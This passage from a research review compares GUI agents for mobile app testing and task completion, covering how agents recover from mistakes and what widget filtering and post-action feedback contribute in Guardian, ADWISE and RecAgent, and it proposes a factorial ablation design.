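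The best evidence on current models in live phone apps comes from Lim, Jang and colleagues' *AndroidFlux* (2026). They replayed AndroidWorld runs up to an agent's first mistake and had other agents continue from just before or just after it. The table shows how often selected models completed the task in 312 such cases.

| Model | Continuing from before the mistake | Continuing from after it |
|---|---|---|
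| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use | 57.7% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.3% | 61.5% |

After one mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about four percentage points and Gemini Flash 3.8 lost none, so these models have less to gain from learning to undo a single error. Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use lost almost 18 points, but none in a smaller set of cases that people had checked. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which specialises in interfaces, did better after a mistake than the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

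Step-by-step reasoning helped only some models recover. It raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate after a mistake from 32.1% to 42.6%, but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's from 34.0% to 21.2%. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on interface tasks, which GPT-5.6 Terra had and Qwen3-VL-32B didn't. That explanation would fit HalluClear's results, but the two models differ in many other ways. Lim and colleagues also built a training set of about 8,500 decisions from agents' runs and report that training on it improves both recovery and ordinary task success.

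Their results also suggest that VeriGUI's recovery rate, which scores only the next action, is a weak indicator of whether the agent will finish the task. When agents continued from a correct next action instead of a wrong one, their task completion rate was 6 to 8 percentage points higher if the mistake came after the third step, but no higher if it came earlier.

Even newer models often fail to recover from errors in other settings. *SecondChance* (2026) tested agents that call software tools instead of tapping a screen. The best of them, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from 16% of errors without help and 27% when given a plan. In one test environment, 40 of the 84 runs that went on to complete the task left the original error in place.

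## What have systems that combine filtering and feedback achieved?

Agents that combine interface filtering with feedback have outperformed the systems their developers compared them with, but it's much less clear how much each part contributed. In a 2026 test, ADWISE found 60.5% of the advertising widgets in 100 apps, while an earlier system called Guardian found 19.2%. ADWISE's developers credit its filter and its check after each action with better choices, but they didn't test it with either one removed. In RecAgent's tests with GPT-4o, filtering alone raised the success rate by 3.0 percentage points, feedback alone by 1.6, and the two together by 7.3.

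### Guardian removes actions that didn't help

*Guardian* (Ran, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for testing apps. Given a goal, such as opening the user's downloaded albums, it has ChatGPT look for a series of taps that reaches it. The researchers had found that language models often ignored testing instructions and stuck to a plan after learning that it was wrong. Guardian therefore handles both problems in ordinary software:

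1. It gives the model a restricted list of actions, so the model can't break a rule by choosing an action that the rule forbids.
2. As the model explores, Guardian checks whether new information has invalidated the plan.
3. If so, it deletes the invalidated actions from the list.
4. It restores the app to its state before those actions.
5. It asks the model for a new plan based on the shorter list.

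If the model tapped "Liked songs" in the example music app to find the downloaded albums, the page that opened would contain only liked songs. Guardian would delete that tap from the list, return to the album page and prompt the model to choose again. A memory that recorded only actions that left the screen unchanged would miss this mistake, because the tap opened a new page.

*ARIA* (2026), a paper on a system for testing car infotainment screens, describes Guardian as moving the rules and the record of the app's state out of the model. Restoring an app's state is easier in a test than on a user's phone.

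Ran, Wang and colleagues tested Guardian on FestiVal, a set of 58 tasks in 23 popular apps. It completed 48.3% of the tasks, or 28. Its average completion, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, was 64.0%. The researchers report these as relative gains of 154% and 132% over the best earlier methods, which implies these baselines:

- Success rate: 48.3% / 2.54 = 19.0%, or 11 tasks
- Average completion: 64.0% / 2.32 = 27.6%

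If a completed task counts as 100%, Guardian got about 30% of the way through the tasks it failed.

The baseline probably had feedback too. *Beyond Pass or Fail* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, reports that GPT-3.5 completed 19% of FestiVal's tasks with Reflexion, which has a model write down what went wrong and try again. It lists 70 tasks in FestiVal instead of 58, so the set may have changed. If Reflexion was the baseline, Guardian completed 17 more tasks than an agent that relied on written feedback. But Guardian restricts the list, bans actions and restores the app, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three features.

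Guardian did far worse in other researchers' tests. *DragonCrawl* (2026) lists completion rates of 1.3% for Guardian and 71.3% for AutoDroid, both published by the developers of VisiDroid, another testing tool. But RecAgent's developers list AutoDroid at only 15.7% on AndroidWorld. A system's success rate on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another.

### How ADWISE looks for advertisements

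ADWISE explores apps to find advertisements that break the rules of app stores and advertising networks. Ma, Ye and Xiao (2026), in *From UI to Code*, describe how it first analyses an app's code without running it. This produces a list of widgets that may show or open advertisements, along with a map of which screens lead to which. ADWISE then runs the app and repeats these steps:

1. It triggers any listed ad widgets on the current screen, and stops if none are left to find.
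2. It gathers guidance on where to go next.
3. It filters the screen's widgets.
4. The model chooses a widget, or answers that none of them will help.
5. ADWISE executes the action.
6. The model compares the screens from before and after the action.
7. ADWISE adds the action and its outcome to a short history, then starts again unless it has reached its step limit.

The guidance comes in three kinds. Path guidance uses the map to give the shortest route to each screen with ad widgets. Semantic guidance summarizes what people use the app for, such as listening to songs. This helps because developers tend to put ads where users go. Structural guidance shows the model similar screens from other apps and identifies the widgets that led to ads in those apps.

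The filter removes widgets that are marked non-clickable, covered or off-screen. These are the three basic rules from the earlier section on filtering, and they have the same weaknesses. On the example screen, they would remove the covered "More apps" button, the kind of widget ADWISE is meant to find. ADWISE might still find it, because it triggers the ad widgets on its list before applying the filter. The filter therefore mainly affects how ADWISE moves between screens.

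After each action, the model receives the two screens, the action and the recent history, and answers five questions:

1. Did the screen change?
2. If so, what changed?
3. If not, why might the action have failed?
4. Should the agent avoid this action from now on?
5. If the action failed, what could the agent try instead?

These questions suit a tap on the disabled Download button, because the model can report that nothing changed, suggest that the button is disabled and recommend signing in. The questions are less suited to a tap that opens the wrong page. Ma, Ye and Xiao intend ADWISE to count an unexpected page as a failure, but the prompt doesn't include the page the agent expected, so the model has to infer it from the action.

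Ma, Ye and Xiao's algorithm only adds the history to the next prompt. It leaves the failed widget on the list, whereas Guardian would delete it. The model can therefore still choose the same ineffective action again, although they say the history prevents this.

An agent's mistakes can also produce false reports. ADWISE classifies a full-screen advertisement as impossible to close if the agent hasn't left it after two actions, on the assumption that the model could easily close an ordinary one. If the close button is an icon wrongly marked non-clickable, the filter deletes it, and ADWISE may report a violation that doesn't exist.

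### ADWISE's results

Ma, Ye and Xiao tested ADWISE on 100 apps containing 271 ad widgets, with GPT-5 as the model. They used real phones because advertising software often doesn't run on emulators. They compared ADWISE with other systems, including Monkey, Android's tool for random testing, and GoalExplorer, which follows its own map of the app's code and uses no language model. They also gave ADWISE's code analysis to some of the other systems.

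| System | Ad widgets found | With ADWISE's code analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 24.0% | 32.8% |
| Guardian | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| GoalExplorer | 34.7% | – |
| ADWISE | 39.9% (without the analysis) | 60.5% |

ADWISE was also faster, taking 10.0 seconds for each widget it found, compared with Guardian's 21.4. It identified 133 rule violations, while GoalExplorer identified 99 and Guardian 62. In a larger study of 2,047 apps that use Meta's advertising software, ADWISE reported 383 violations. The researchers checked ten reports from each of three categories, and all 30 were correct.

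Guardian found fewer ad widgets than random tapping, probably because it works toward a single goal, while this test rewards visiting many screens. Random testing is fast but can get stuck, for example on a screen that requires a sensible answer. *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps* (2026) describes a compromise, a system that explores at random and consults a model only when exploration stops reaching new kinds of screen. The model then receives a list without covered widgets and a history of earlier attempts, so this system also combines filtering with memory.

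### Did the filter and the check help ADWISE?

Ma, Ye and Xiao say that filtering improves the accuracy of the model's choices and saves steps, and that the check after each action breaks loops. Both claims are plausible, but their ablation does not test them, because every version keeps the filter, the check and the history. It removes only the three kinds of guidance, one at a time. The table converts their percentages into numbers of widgets. "AdView" widgets display an advertisement directly, "popup" widgets open one from an advertising network, and "native" widgets are the developer's own links to promoted apps or websites.

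| Version | AdView (of 122) | Popup (of 51) | Native (of 98) | Total (of 271) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADWISE | 84 | 30 | 50 | 164 (60.5%) |
| No path guidance | 64 | 28 | 36 | 128 (47.2%) |
| No semantic guidance | 60 | 24 | 35 | 119 (43.9%) |
| No structural guidance | 47 | 27 | 21 | 95 (35.1%) |
| Guardian with ADWISE's code analysis | 45 | 27 | 22 | 94 (34.7%) |
| GoalExplorer | 49 | 20 | 25 | 94 (34.7%) |

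Without structural guidance, ADWISE found only one more widget than Guardian with the same code analysis, and the two found almost the same number of each type. This suggests that ADWISE's lead over Guardian comes mainly from its structural guidance about where developers usually put advertisements, and that its filter and check add little to what Guardian already had.

But this comparison is weak evidence against filtering and checking, because Guardian also restricts the model's choices and replans after mistakes. Both systems' filters could be very useful and their scores still be equal. The two systems may also have run on different models. Ma, Ye and Xiao ran ADWISE on GPT-5 but don't say which model they used for Guardian, which its developers had built with ChatGPT. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered ADWISE's score by 3 widgets, and replacing it with Llama 4 Maverick lowered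 it by 13. An older model might have lowered it more.

Similar totals can also come from very different methods. GoalExplorer found 94 widgets as well, without a language model that could hallucinate a button.

The number of widgets found is also a poor measure of how well the model chose its actions. An agent that taps ten buttons that do nothing before reaching an advertisement scores the same as one that goes straight there, provided both reach it before the step limit. The ablation does not count invalid taps or repeated failures.

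Removing one part at a time can also give misleading results when the parts depend on one another. When the three kinds of guidance were removed separately, ADWISE found 36, 45 and 69 fewer widgets, or 150 in total. If these losses added up, ADWISE without any guidance would find 14 widgets, far fewer than random tapping finds. The kinds of guidance therefore probably reinforce one another. The filter and the check might likewise help much more when the agent has guidance on where to go.

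One version of ADWISE shows a limit of checking each action separately. When the map covered only screens within two taps, ADWISE found 123 widgets, five fewer than with no map. Ma, Ye and Xiao concluded from the records of these runs that the agent had probably become stuck among nearby screens. A check for failed taps would not detect this problem if every tap opened a real screen.

### RecAgent tests filtering and feedback separately

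RecAgent, which Hao, Wang and Zhou (2025) built on M3A in *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent*, filters widgets by relevance instead of by whether they work. A model first sets a small goal, such as tapping the search bar. RecAgent then looks for widgets that seem relevant to that goal by matching keywords, comparing the meaning of the texts, and asking a language model. It keeps any widget that at least one of these methods picks. In an example where the goal was to open a shopping app, this shortened the list from 47 elements to 5.

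After each action, RecAgent uses a model to compare the old and new screens with the subgoal. If the action failed, RecAgent goes back, deletes the failed choice from the shortlist and asks for another. It can also ask the user about preferences, such as how sweet a coffee should be, but the tests did not use this feature.

The ban may not last long. The researchers say RecAgent stores every outcome in its memory, but their published algorithm skips the memory update after a failed action. It also builds a new shortlist at each step. If the actual program works the same way, the agent could choose the same dead button again when it returns to that screen.

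Hao, Wang and Zhou tested all four combinations of the shortlist and the feedback on AndroidWorld, using GPT-4o.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 40.5% | 42.1% |
| Shortlist | 43.5% | 47.8% |

Feedback added 1.6 percentage points with the full list and 4.3 with the shortlist. The 2.7-point difference between these gains is called the interaction. A positive interaction makes sense because an agent with only a few candidates left after a failure is more likely to find the right one.

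But 2.7 points is only about three of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. If the results in the four cells were independent, chance alone would typically shift the interaction by about nine points in either direction. Using the same tasks in each cell reduces that uncertainty, but probably not enough to tell whether the interaction is real.

The baseline is also uncertain. The 40.5% matches the M3A score that the researchers cite from an earlier paper, so they may not have run that condition themselves. The EcoAgent paper reports 28.4% for M3A on the same benchmark. The 12-point difference between these scores is larger than any effect in the table.

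A second ablation tested the filter on 62 crowded screens from Chinese apps, many with hundreds of elements. The agent had to perform one action on each screen, such as liking a post or refreshing the page.

| Filter | Correct actions, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Keywords only | 33 |
| Similar meaning only | 35 |
| Language model only | 41 |
| All three | 43 |

The worst filter lost seven correct actions, while the best gained three. Hao, Wang and Zhou explain that matching by keywords and similar meanings alone often misses the widget the agent needs. For instance, an unlabelled heart icon has no text to match with "like this post". The language model can consider what a widget does, but using it adds another model call, and it can make its own mistakes.

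RecAgent's experiment comes closest to separating the effects of filtering and feedback, but its "feedback" combines a judgement of the last action, a return to the previous screen and a ban on the failed choice. M3A keeps its own summary of each step, so the version "without feedback" still had some feedback.

### An experiment with eight conditions

To separate the effects of the filter, the comparison and the memory, researchers would need to test all eight combinations of having each one on or off.

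| Condition | Filter | Comparison | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | Off |
| 6 | On | Off | On |
| 7 | Off | On | On |
| 8 | On | On | On |

RecAgent's four versions correspond roughly to conditions 1, 2, 7 and 8. Every version of ADWISE in the ablation corresponds to condition 8.

The filter's average effect is the mean of four differences in success rate: condition 2 minus 1, 5 minus 3, 6 minus 4, and 8 minus 7. If the filter helps much more in the last pair than in the first, it works better in combination with feedback. This design also avoids a problem with PrecogUI's ablation, in which Kang and colleagues added components one at a time, so each component's measured effect could depend on the order.

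All eight conditions should use a numbered list and reject invalid numbers. Otherwise, turning on the filter would also change the answer format, which can by itself prevent hallucinated targets. The unfiltered list should include the same text and attributes for each widget as the filtered one.

The effect of memory is harder to isolate, because an agent that doesn't compare screens can't detect which actions failed. In conditions 4 and 6, the memory could list the actions tried on the current screen without their outcomes. In conditions 7 and 8, it would include the outcomes. The memory should also only advise the agent, because banning actions would shorten the list of available actions and so act as a second filter. Researchers could test a ban in an additional condition.

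When components are compared, everything else should stay the same. *VLAA-GUI* provides a useful example from desktop computers. It compared components on a fixed set of 60 tasks, with the same language model, grounding model, available actions and 100-step limit. It also used the same loop-detection rules for every task.

Pass rates can distinguish systems only if the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) compared an app-testing agent with and without a memory of earlier testing. On easy tasks, both versions passed all 21 runs, although the one with memory used fewer actions. On harder tasks that were ready to run, the agent passed 18 of 18 runs with memory and 3 of 18 without. The testing tasks that Ran, Li and colleagues took from the messaging app WeChat were too hard to distinguish systems, because none of the eight models they tested completed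 any of them.

Even a large experiment might not detect a small interaction between components. Running 60 tasks three times in each condition would take 1,440 runs. With success rates near 50% and independent runs, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for each component's average effect and 10 for an interaction between two components. Detecting an interaction as small as RecAgent's 2.7 points would take more than 20,000 runs. Comparing the same tasks across conditions would reduce that number, but repeating a task adds less information than using a new one.

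An easier addition would be to start all eight conditions from the same saved moments, such as just after a tap on a disabled button, and record what the agent does next. This would give many more observations than running whole tasks, and it would measure the errors each component is supposed to prevent. Researchers should also count the errors each component could add.

| Component | Should reduce | Could add |
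|---|---|---|
| Filter | Taps on disabled, covered or missing widgets | Steps where the needed widget is no longer on the list |
| Comparison | Steps that assume a failed action worked | Repeats of actions that had already worked |
| Memory | Repeats of failed actions in the same state | Refusals to try a button that has started to work |

Ran, Li and colleagues' benchmark counts all repeated actions, but that count wouldn't be enough to measure the effect of memory, because some repeated actions are correct. For example, an agent that sets a timer to three minutes may need to tap the plus button three times.
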